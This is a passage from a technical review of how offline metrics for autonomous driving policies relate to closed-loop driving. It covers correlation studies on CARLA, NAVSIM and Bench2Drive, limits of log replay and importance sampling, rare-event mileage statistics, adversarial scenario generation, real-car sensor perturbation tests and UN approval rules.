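At 30 plans per second, the constant-velocity rule ranked first because it let DESPOT consider many more possibilities in the time available. The advantage of the simple rules nearly disappeared when DESPOT had more time. Faster computers would have a similar effect, so the ranking at 30 plans per second may not hold on current hardware.

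The study tested only eight predictors in one simulator, and the car knew the exact position of everyone around it. The correlation between driving quality and prediction accuracy while driving may also arise partly because good driving makes prediction easier. A car that drives smoothly probably provokes fewer sudden reactions, which makes the traffic around it easier to predict.

Measuring a predictor's accuracy while the car drives also requires a closed-loop simulation, and a tester who has one can score the driving directly. Accuracy on recorded data is still useful for finding specific faults, such as a predictor that never predicts that cyclists will turn. To choose between predictors, the tester should run each one with the planner and computer that the car will use. These results concern predictions of other road users. Errors in the ego vehicle's own plan may relate differently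 to how well it drives, because the plan directly controls its motion.

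## Checking whether an offline score predicts closed-loop driving

Tran and colleagues found that a predictor's accuracy on recordings poorly predicted how well a car drove with it. Any offline score for a driving policy, meaning a score computed from logs without letting the policy drive, may have the same problem. Developers rely on such scores because a closed-loop test in a simulator can take hours per policy. To check whether an offline score identifies the policies that drive better, a tester can score a group of policies both offline and in closed loop, then compare the two rankings.

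### The procedure

1. Collect policies that differ about as much as those the offline score will have to rank.
2. Score each policy offline, on logs that none of them trained on.
3. Run the same trained networks in closed loop, several times each if the results vary between runs.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, with a confidence interval.
5. List the inversions, which are pairs of policies whose order differs between the two tests, and watch their rollouts to find out why.
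6. If the offline score has weights fitted to these results, repeat steps 2 to 4 with policies that played no part in the fitting.

There are two common measures of correlation. Pearson's measures how closely the points lie along a straight line when the two scores are plotted against each other. Spearman's uses only the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If the offline measure is an error, a useful one correlates negatively with driving quality, though papers often report only the correlation's absolute value.

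Most of the studies below measure closed-loop driving with the CARLA simulator's Driving Score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. In the Bench2Drive benchmark, hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A policy that does each once and completes 80 per cent of its route scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

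### From steering errors to rule-based scores

Felipe Codevilla and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of offline scores with closed-loop driving in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), the policies drove in CARLA's two simplest towns, and the only closed-loop measure was how often they completed a route. The offline test covered steering but not throttle or braking. Ordinary steering error correlated only weakly with success, and giving more weight to errors at high speed did not help.

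Two other metrics predicted closed-loop driving better. Quantized classification error (QCE) sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts a mistake when the policy and the expert fall into different groups. Thresholded relative error (TRE) counts a mistake when the policy's steering differs from the expert's by more than 10 per cent of the expert's. Steering 0.03 when the expert steers 0.02 is therefore a mistake, but steering 0.65 when the expert steers 0.60 is not, so TRE allows larger absolute errors in bends than on straight roads.

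Daniel Dauner and colleagues examined this question for planned paths in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), they found no meaningful correlation between average or final displacement error and closed-loop driving. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the planner that ranked first in the open-loop test drove poorly in closed loop. The same problem had appeared earlier in ChauffeurNet, whose M0 model predicted human driving better than M4 but never recovered from perturbed trajectories.

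Around the same time, two groups showed that a policy could do well on nuScenes, then the usual open-loop benchmark, without any input showing the road. Zhai and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small network that bypasses perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple network given only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, could match the best published results.

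The shortcut works because about 75 per cent of nuScenes scenes show simple straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a network without cameras has an error of 0.2 metres in those scenes and 2 metres in the rest, for an average of 0.65 metres. A network with cameras might have an error of 0.5 metres in the straight scenes and 1.2 metres in the rest, for an average of 0.68 metres. The network without cameras ranks higher even though it fails in most scenes that require a decision.

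AD-MLP completed none of Bench2Drive's 220 closed-loop routes successfully, and its Driving Score was 18. It also did badly on the benchmark's open-loop test, where its average error of 3.64 metres was the worst in Guo and colleagues' comparison. The next worst was 1.96 metres. Each Bench2Drive route contains a hazardous situation, so the car's past motion is a much poorer guide to its future motion than in nuScenes. The problem with the nuScenes result was therefore as much the choice of scenes as the use of displacement error.

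NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, changed both. It selects scenes where the car's past motion doesn't reveal what it will do next, and it replaces the distance from the human's path with rules. Its score, the PDM Score or PDMS, is

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

These parts are the same as in the later EPDMS, except that C is a single comfort score and the simulation uses log replay instead of reactive traffic. In nuPlan, the overall score matched closed-loop results better than displacement errors did. The next two studies examine whether this also holds in other simulators.

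### 82 variants of one network

Aich and colleagues thought Codevilla's test was too easy. They used 36 CARLA routes with an average length of 1.5 kilometres, and compared policies by Driving Score as well as success rate. All 82 policies were variants of TransFuser, a network that plans from camera images and lidar. The variants differed in their image-processing network, whether they used lidar, and their stage of training. To widen the range of ability, the team also randomly switched off 10 to 30 per cent of the network's units in some policies during driving.

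The table shows the Pearson correlation with Driving Score. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in Driving Score that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Offline metric | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| QCE | 0.22 | 5% |
| TRE | 0.56 | 31% |
| Best of the older metrics | about 0.61 | 37% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 | 48% |

The paper gives the third figure only indirectly, as a gain of 0.08 for the new metric. The figure is probably for final displacement error, which did better than both QCE and TRE, so displacement error is sometimes useful.

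QCE's low figure may partly reflect its threshold. Aich and colleagues set the boundary between "straight" and "turning" at 0.5, the midpoint of their steering range. If full lock is 1, a policy that steers 0.4 left when the expert steers 0.4 right has no QCE error, because both count as straight.

The new metric gives more weight to frames where the network is unsure. For each frame, the software runs the network several times, with different units switched off at random, and calculates the variance u of the outputs. It then computes

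UWE = Σ βₜ · mean(u^γ · Eₜ)

Eₜ is an ordinary error, such as the absolute or squared error in steering and throttle. The exponent γ sets how strongly uncertainty affects the score, and the weights βₜ combine the different errors. With γ = 1, an error at a junction where the variance is 0.04 counts four times as much as the same error on a straight road where the variance is 0.01. This reduces the influence of uneventful driving, which makes up most of the recorded data.

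The paper calls the weights βₜ "optimized" but doesn't describe a test on policies left out of the optimisation. The 0.69 therefore shows how well the metric can fit these 82 variants, and new policies might give a lower figure. There are only a few weights, so the drop may be small, but the lead over the older metrics is small too. If all 82 variants were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.79, but many are the same network at different stages of training, so the real uncertainty is larger.

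Aich and colleagues also scored every policy using uncertainty values from a single network. The correlation was 0.67 when that network was trained for 10 passes through the data and 0.73 when it was trained for 40. The metric seems to work mainly by picking out difficult frames, and it doesn't need each policy's own uncertainty. This makes it more practical, but the check used the same 82 policies. A better check would fit the weights on most of the image-processing networks and test them on the others.

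The new metric also correlated better with Driving Score than the PDM Score did. The PDM Score did worse in CARLA than in nuPlan, perhaps because CARLA's traffic reacts to the car and its physics is more complex.

Two tests with small vehicles gave mixed support for weighting the error by uncertainty. Indoors, with traffic lights and with moving toys as obstacles, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every closed-loop measure. On a longer outdoor route, the ordinary error in steering and throttle correlated better with Driving Score than the uncertainty-weighted error did. The outdoor result is more relevant to ordinary roads, but driving a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza is still very different from driving in traffic.

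### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues searched published papers for planners with both a NAVSIM score and a Bench2Drive Driving Score, and found eight with complete results. They ran no new tests. Ranks are in brackets.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving Score | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 1 |
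| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 48/504 = 0.905

This is a high figure, and unrelated rankings would rarely agree so well. But eight planners can't determine it precisely. A standard way to get an interval is to convert ρ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

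z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = 1.50

The standard error of z is about √(1.06/(n − 3)) = 0.46, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 2.40. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is 0.54 to 0.98, or roughly 0.5 to 0.98 because the method is only approximate for so few planners. If the true correlation were at the lower end, the offline score would often pick the worse of two planners.

Three of the 28 pairs of planners reverse order between PDMS and closed-loop driving. One is the top two planners, so choosing the planner with the best PDMS would not have selected the best one in closed loop. The other two pair SafeDrive with VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which rank below it on PDMS but above it in closed loop.

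Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution. It has the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and they argue that it lost points in Bench2Drive for driving too slowly. But they also state that the scoring protocol used for these figures reports slow driving separately and doesn't count it in the Driving Score. SafeDrive's NAVSIM progress score (84.3) is also higher than VADv2's (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt's (81.8).

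Caution could still have lowered SafeDrive's score if the planner got stuck in traffic and didn't finish its routes. Chance may also have contributed, since a planner's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs and most published scores come from a single run. But SafeDrive is 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt and 9 behind VADv2, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The cause remains unknown without SafeDrive's route completion and infraction data, which would show whether it stopped too often or crashed.

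Another possible cause, which affects all eight planners, is that the two benchmarks involve different training data. NAVSIM uses real camera images, while Bench2Drive supplies its own training data from the CARLA simulator. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained their planner iPad separately for each benchmark. Wang and colleagues tried to match the configurations, but acknowledge that differences in training data or image-processing networks may remain. The correlation therefore probably compares two separately trained versions of each of the eight designs, rather than the same trained policy on both benchmarks.

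The paper also concludes that progress is the best single predictor of closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation is 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. This order depends on including one planner, SafeDrive. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.93 for staying on the road and 0.89 for progress, so the conclusion is too fragile to guide the design of a benchmark.

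The simpler score the paper proposes, NC · DAC · EP, ranks the planners as accurately as the full PDMS. Several other combinations the team tried do too, including the sum of DAC and EP, so the data can't show which formula is best.

Wang and colleagues compared seven planners and report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score, which isn't statistically significant. The ranks in their table give −0.14 instead. Both correlations are weak, but with seven planners the interval around −0.14 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so a strong relationship remains possible. Individual cases are more informative. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven (0.73 metres) but the second-worst Driving Score. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, two versions of a planner called TCP had the same open-loop error of 1.70 metres, but one had a Driving Score of 41 and the other 60. TCP predicts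 both waypoints and control commands. The better version apparently drove from the waypoints alone, and displacement error doesn't measure which output a planner drives from.

### Checkpoints, larger models and longer drives

A developer often has to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different points in training. Guo and colleagues examined this choice for the planner iPad. They took 20 checkpoints from the later part of training, for two versions of iPad, and ran each on Bench2Drive. They computed the offline scores on recorded CARLA drives, using log replay, a three-second plan and rules similar to NAVSIM's.

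The overall offline score and the progress score correlated positively with closed-loop driving. The collision-avoidance and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer offline tended to drive worse. The comfort score also correlated negatively, perhaps because Bench2Drive's hazards often require hard braking. Displacement error correlated negatively too, but this is desirable for an error measure because it means checkpoints closer to the expert's path tended to drive better.

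Guo and colleagues suspect that log replay caused the negative collision results. The results may also reflect a trade-off between progress and the collision score. A checkpoint that drives further in three seconds gets closer to other cars and loses points for it, while a slower one looks safe but may not complete its routes. Late in training, checkpoints may differ mostly in how far they drive. If the calculation pooled the two versions of the planner, a difference between them could also have produced the pattern.

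The results are quite different when the policies differ in size. Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), trained models of one family with increasing amounts of data and computation. According to Wang and colleagues, both the open-loop loss and the closed-loop failure rate followed a power law, of the form

η(C) = a·C^b + K

Here η is the failure rate and C is presumably the computation used in training. When b is negative, the failure rate falls towards a floor K as C grows. This can help a developer judge whether a larger version of the same model will drive better, but it is less helpful for choosing between two models of the same size, because the shared trend comes from size. Wang and colleagues add that the relationship does not hold across different designs.

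Even for scale, the evidence is mixed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, cite two studies in which offline gains from more data did not carry over reliably to closed-loop driving. In their own experiment, they converted 421 NAVSIM scenes to run in a simulator, scored several planners offline on four-second plans, and then let them drive for 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The correlation between the offline and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive was longer than the plan.

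The good agreement at four seconds is expected, because both tests then cover the same scene and use nearly the same rules. The decline afterwards is consistent with drift, but its rate is uncertain because only about five planners were compared.

Training a planner to raise its offline score can apparently make its driving worse. DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of DiffusionDrive that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, using an offline score as the reward. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM. But in eight-second drives, Zhao and colleagues measured a closed-loop score of 30 for DiffusionDriveV2 and 43 for the original. The new version also completed less of its route on average, 46 per cent compared with 61.

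### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Policies | Offline and closed-loop tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aich and colleagues | 82 variants of one network | Both in CARLA | 0.22 to 0.69, depending on the metric |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 designs | Real logs, then CARLA | 0.90 for PDMS |
| Guo and colleagues | 20 checkpoints, two versions of one planner | Both in CARLA | Positive overall, negative for collisions |
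| Zhao and colleagues | About 5 designs | Both in one simulator | Declines on drives longer than 4 seconds |

**The range of policies** probably matters most. Wang's eight planners have Driving Scores from 46 to 89, and the three weakest are in the same order in both tests. Without those three, the squared rank differences still add up to 8, but with only five planners the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of five planners would agree at least this well about 17 per cent of the time. The offline score separates planners of 2023 from those of 2026 well, but there is much less evidence that it can separate the best current planners, which is what most developers need.

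**Using the same simulator for both tests** should raise the correlation, because the images, vehicle dynamics and training data match. But Wang found a higher correlation across two very different benchmarks than any in Aich's study, so this factor can't explain the main disagreement. Errors in a shared simulator also affect both tests, so comparing the results won't reveal them. NAVSIM v2's comparison with nuPlan has the same weakness.

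Changing the simulator can also upset a ranking completely. Four planners appear both on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard and in Zhao and colleagues' eight-second test, if the planner they call LEAD is the leaderboard's LTFv6:

| Planner | NAVSIM v2 leaderboard | Eight-second drives |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| LTF | 25.1 | 50.1 |

The rank correlation between the offline and closed-loop scores is exactly 0. Four planners are too few to support a firm conclusion. They were also trained on real images but drove from computer-generated ones, which may have affected some more than others. Still, DrivoR's large lead on the leaderboard did not carry over to closed-loop driving.

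Reactive traffic can change the results in both directions. If a policy cuts in closely ahead of another car, that car may brake or swerve in a reactive simulation, with consequences that log replay doesn't show. A policy that keeps far from other traffic scores well in log replay but may never find a gap in reactive traffic. Zhao and colleagues ran three planners with log replay, with car-following traffic and with deliberately dangerous traffic. The scores changed, but the ranking stayed the same, with RAP first, DiffusionDrive second and DiffusionDriveV2 third.

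**Whether the policies share a design** affects what the correlation means. A developer can't use a correlation across designs to choose between checkpoints of one design, because the two relationships can differ. Suppose design A has two checkpoints with offline scores of 80 and 82 and Driving Scores of 60 and 64, while design B has two with offline scores of 86 and 88 and Driving Scores of 50 and 54. Within each design, the checkpoint with the higher offline score drives better, but across all four the correlation is negative. A correlation can also be positive across designs and negative within one, which may be why avoiding collisions has a positive correlation across Wang's designs and a negative one across iPad's checkpoints.

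### What to ask for before trusting an offline ranking

A correlation between offline scores and closed-loop driving is stronger evidence for ranking new policies if the policies tested were similar to them. If two new planners are 1 point apart on PDMS, a correlation based on planners 10 points apart is weak support for preferring the higher-scoring one. Testing more policies also makes the estimated correlation more precise. With 30 policies instead of eight, the same correlation of 0.905 would have a confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.95.

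The report should also confirm that both tests used the same trained networks, and state how much closed-loop scores vary between runs. If one policy's score varies by 5 points between runs, a 3-point lead in closed loop doesn't establish which policy is better, even if the offline scores favor the same policy.

Papers should also state the scoring protocol. Hydra-NeXt's Driving Score is 65.9 when slow driving is penalized and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's more lenient rules. Guan and colleagues recommend comparing results only when their protocols match, and separating claims based on open-loop tests, log replay and reactive traffic.

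A simple check is to score a policy that has no cameras or other view of the road, such as AD-MLP. If it scores close to the leading policies offline, the scenes are too easy or the metric is measuring the wrong thing. Fitted weights, such as those in the uncertainty-weighted error, also need to be tested on policies that weren't used to fit them.

Finally, some policies, such as DiffusionDriveV2, are trained on the offline score itself. A correlation measured on policies trained in other ways doesn't apply to them, and only a closed-loop test can show whether their higher scores mean better driving.

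## What recorded drives cannot show about safety

Even if an offline score ranked policies exactly as closed-loop simulation does, it would not show how often the best policy would injure someone. A log records what happened around one driver on one occasion, and in most logs nothing went wrong. Simulation and statistics can estimate some of what the log leaves out, but only with assumptions that the tester can't check against the log.

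### Other people do not react

Log replay can produce false collisions. For example, a recorded car may hit the policy's car from behind when the policy slows down to recover. Suo, Wong and colleagues measured this effect in *MIXSIM*, using simulated highway traffic. They made the ego vehicle brake where it had originally kept going, and chose scenes in which the other drivers could reasonably avoid it. The collision rate was 2.92 per cent with replayed traffic and 1.28 per cent with their traffic model. The model infers each driver's route from the original scene and keeps it, so a car that took an exit still takes it. A neural network chooses each car's steering and acceleration at every step, so the car can brake or swerve.

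Reactive traffic can also produce collisions that were not in the original scenes. When the ego vehicle repeated its original path and MIXSIM controlled the rest of the traffic, the collision rate was 1.17 per cent, although the original scenes had no collisions. Most of the 1.28 per cent therefore probably came from the traffic model rather than the braking. Another model, which the team trained by behaviour cloning and held to the original paths, had a collision rate of 4.70 per cent, which was worse than replay.

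The choice of traffic can also affect which planner looks safest. Ghosh and colleagues ran several planners through their 2,201 roadworks scenes with both kinds of traffic:

| Planner | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | 51.8% | 39.1% |
| Pluto | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Pluto with rule-based safety check | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| PDM-Closed | 2.2% | 1.8% |

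Under log replay, PDM-Closed collided less than half as often as Pluto did with the safety check. With reactive traffic, their collision rates were about the same, differing by 0.2 points, or about four scenes.

The drop in collisions doesn't prove that the collisions that disappeared were false. The reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which in its standard form has no reaction delay. Suppose the policy brakes at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s with a car 10 metres behind at the same speed. A simulated driver who brakes equally hard at the same moment stays 10 metres behind. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 22.5 metres before braking and hits the policy's car.

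Log replay also hides collisions, because the other road users in the log had adapted to the human driver. Suppose the human signalled before merging, and the driver behind slowed by 3 m/s for four seconds, which opened the gap by 12 metres. In replay, the gap opens even if the policy signals late or not at all, and the policy merges safely into space that a real driver might not have left.

The best remedy is to run each scene with log replay and with at least two traffic models, including one whose drivers react slowly. The tester should first run each traffic model with the test car following the human driver's recorded path, to count the collisions that the model causes by itself. If a policy's result depends on the traffic, the tester should watch those runs and report the range of results.

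### The log holds one outcome

If the human driver passed a parked van, the log does not show what would have happened if the car had waited behind it. Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating the results of one policy from records of another. It gives more weight to recorded drives that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a drive is

w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

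Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action aₜ in the situation sₜ, μ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the human does, and Π denotes the product of the ratios over all steps. The tester multiplies the outcome of each drive by its weight and averages the results.

This can work well for one or two decisions, but an eight-second drive with ten actions per second has 80 decisions. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the human to take each recorded action, the weight is 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.0002. One drive with the high weight counts as much as 9 million drives with the low one, although the policy's probabilities differ from the human's by only 10 per cent at each step.

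Those are extreme cases, because in a real drive some ratios are above 1 and others below. Suppose the human picks one of two actions at random at every step, with equal probability, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent. The ratios are again 1.1 and 0.9, but now both occur in the same drive, and 1,000 weighted drives are as informative as about 450 ordinary ones. If the policy's probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the effective number of drives falls by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Reweighting long drives therefore works only for policies that nearly copy the human, which are the ones the tester least needs it for.

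The log contains the human's actions but not their probabilities, so the tester has to estimate those probabilities, μ. A policy that gives one exact steering angle for each situation almost never matches the recorded angle, so nearly every drive gets a weight of zero. And if no driver in the log waited behind the van, the tester cannot learn what waiting leads to, however the drives are weighted.

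A tester can reduce the problem by treating a whole manoeuvre as one decision. Suppose human drivers waited at 300 of 1,000 similar gaps in traffic, and the policy would wait at 60 per cent of them. Drives in which the human waited get a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the others get 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. The weighted outcomes give a usable estimate of how the policy's choices would turn out if a human carried them out. They don't show how well the policy itself would carry them out, which the tester can check in closed-loop simulation.

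### Dangerous events are rare

If an event happens at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their best-known answer, quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, is that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

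The current American rate is nearly the same. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an early estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the requirement 3.0/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 272 million miles. The test has to be longer as human drivers become safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles.

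These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the requirement at the 2025 rate rises to about 430 million miles. A car whose true death rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would need roughly 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer. Strictly speaking, the mile count starts again whenever the developer changes the software.

Driving logs are too small to measure how often a policy would cause deaths. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, nuPlan's 1,282 hours come to about 32,000 miles. If a policy drove all of them in simulation without a collision, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its collision rate is below about one per 10,700 miles. That limit is about 8,500 times the death rate for human drivers, which is one per 91 million miles, so even a perfect result on the whole dataset could not show whether the policy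 would cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

The logs also contain few or no examples of rare situations. Ghosh and colleagues turned to dashcam videos because recording fleets capture too few roadworks. Diffusion Planner, which scores 90 on ordinary nuPlan scenes with log replay, scored 24 on their roadworks scenes. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, which counted leaving the human driver's lanes as a fault. Without that rule, the planner scored 31.

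A tester can get more from limited data by testing each dangerous situation separately and then accounting for how often it occurs. Suppose a car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the policy handles 3,000 varied cut-ins in simulation without a collision. Its failure rate per cut-in is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, so cut-ins cause less than one collision per 10 million miles. Getting the same result from randomly sampled driving would take 30 million miles. But the calculation covers only cut-ins, and it depends on a good estimate of their frequency and on realistic simulation.

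### Small displacements and sudden dangers

A recovery test starts from a state close to good driving, such as 1 metre off-centre or 5 degrees off the lane direction. Many serious dangers come from other road users, and a recovery test does not measure whether the policy slows down before they appear. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². At 10 m/s the car stops after about 11 metres, but at 13 m/s it needs 17 metres and hits the pedestrian. The outcome depends on whether the policy had already slowed down, for example because parked vans blocked its view.

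Testers can build such dangers into recorded scenes. Wang, Pun and colleagues, in *AdvSim*, search for changes to other vehicles' motion that make a self-driving system fail:

1. Pick a vehicle that could get in the ego vehicle's way.
2. Change its starting state, acceleration and steering within set limits, and compute its new path with a bicycle model.
3. Replace this path with the closest one that hits neither another road user nor the ego vehicle's original path.
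4. Edit the recorded lidar scans to show the vehicle in its new position, including the shadow where it now blocks the view.
5. Run the self-driving system on the edited scans and score how dangerous its plan is.
6. Use the score to choose the next change, and repeat.

Step 3 keeps the human's original path free of collisions, so the system always has at least one way to avoid a collision. The team needed 75 attempts per scene with the most efficient search method.

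The search raised the collision rate of P3, a lidar-based planner, from 8.5 to 32.0 per cent. The change to the other vehicle presumably exposed a real weakness in most of the scenes that P3 failed, but the test was open-loop, so P3 made one five-second plan and could not correct it. This may also explain why P3 collided in 8.5 per cent of the unchanged scenes.

As in the test with bent roads, the 32 per cent figure is based on the worst case in each scene, so it isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving. The figure also depends on which system the search targets. Scenes that the team built to defeat a simple imitation network made P3 collide in only 6.8 per cent of cases, less often than the original scenes did. To compare two policies fairly, a tester would have to run a separate search for each, with the same number of attempts, or pool the scenes.

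Some of the dangerous vehicles also behave implausibly. Suo and colleagues compared a search modelled on AdvSim with one that changes only a vehicle's route and leaves the driving to their traffic model. The AdvSim-style search caused a collision in 43.7 per cent of attacks, and the route-only search in 26.5 per cent. But the AdvSim-style search also produced less realistic sideways accelerations, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.53 on a scale where 0 means they match the original traffic and 1 means no overlap. Neither search produced ordinary driving, so a person should still check whether a failure could plausibly happen before the developer acts on it.

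Adversarial scenes are also useful for training. When Wang and colleagues retrained P3 on them, its collision rate fell from 32.0 to 17.7 per cent on adversarial scenes and from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent on the original ones. Further training on difficult real scenes alone lowered the adversarial rate to 21.1 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from training on harder scenes, whether or not they were adversarial.

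### From a recording to a real car

Few studies have checked offline results on a full-sized vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did so with 72 ways of corrupting camera and lidar data, such as blur, fog and missing points. They first applied the corruptions to a recording, then injected most of them live into the sensors of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They tested a network that steers from a single camera and a lidar system with separate perception and planning. The study covers more than a million predictions and 48 hours of driving.

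Robustness on the recording did not directly predict robustness when driving the car. For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the street was 0.56. Simulated raindrops caused an average squared error of 0.80, yet the car completed the route with the heaviest raindrops. Glass blur, which distorts an image like frosted glass, caused an error of only 0.23, but the car oversteered and failed at the three highest of five strengths.

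For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. The system's average detection rate close to the car stayed high, but detections of parked vehicles briefly disappeared and returned between frames. These gaps may have kept the planner from settling on a path, an effect that an average over a recording can't show.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that, for the camera network, none of the five corruptions with the largest steering errors on the recording were among the five that caused the most failures on the street. This is weaker evidence than the correlations. Their results list one outcome per corruption and strength, so many corruptions tie for the highest failure rate, and the choice of the worst five is partly arbitrary.

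Even tests that corrupted the sensors of a moving car did not fully predict how it would behave in bad weather. The camera network coped with simulated raindrops but failed in all three runs with real raindrops, on a slightly longer route. Across four real conditions (a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops), it failed in 11 of 12 runs. After further training on corrupted images, it completed all 12, so the simulated corruptions were more useful for training than for predicting which conditions would cause failures.

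The evidence comes from one car at 20 km/h on one 450-metre street that was also in the camera network's training data. The study perturbs sensors, not trajectories, so it does not show whether simulated results from displaced starts would hold on the road. A tester could check this by repeating a sample of the simulated starts on a closed track, as Amini and colleagues did with their Prius, and comparing each result with its simulated counterpart.

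### What regulators ask of simulation

No recovery rate or prediction error is enough to get a self-driving car approved under the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Their virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and manufacturers must monitor the cars' performance after the sale. The start date is uncertain. WAM says the rules take effect about a month after the vote, but a UN official told AFP, in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, that he expected January 2027.

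The manufacturer sets out its evidence in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, describes this as a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, and notes that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance measure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists virtual, track and road tests as parts of one validation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in March a co-chair of the group behind the drafts said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

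A recovery rate of 95 per cent therefore does not by itself determine whether a policy passes or fails. The manufacturer has to explain which risk the test addresses, why the displacements resemble errors that the car makes, and why the simulator's results can be trusted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance to the rules covers frameworks for judging a simulator's credibility but adds no new obligations. The most convincing evidence would be a comparison of the same policy driving the same manoeuvres in the simulator and on a track, with the differences reported. Such a comparison would have identified the NVIDIA networks that improved in simulation but drove worse on the road.

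### Claims that a recovery test can support

A failed recovery is often more informative than a successful one, because one confirmed failure disproves the claim that a policy always recovers. The table gives examples of claims a developer might make.

| Claim | Does a recovery test support it? |
|---|---|
| Version B recovers from more of these 500 starts than version A | Yes, if both had the same traffic, images and controller, and the gap is too large for chance |
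| On the motorways in these logs, the policy fails from under 1 per cent of starts with shifts of up to 1 metre | Yes, for this simulator, after 299 random starts without a failure |
| The policy can't recover from a 2-metre shift at 15 m/s | Yes, for the starts tested, if a reference planner can recover and the images are sound |
| The policy recovers equally well in heavy rain | No, unless the logs include heavy rain and the simulator reproduces it |
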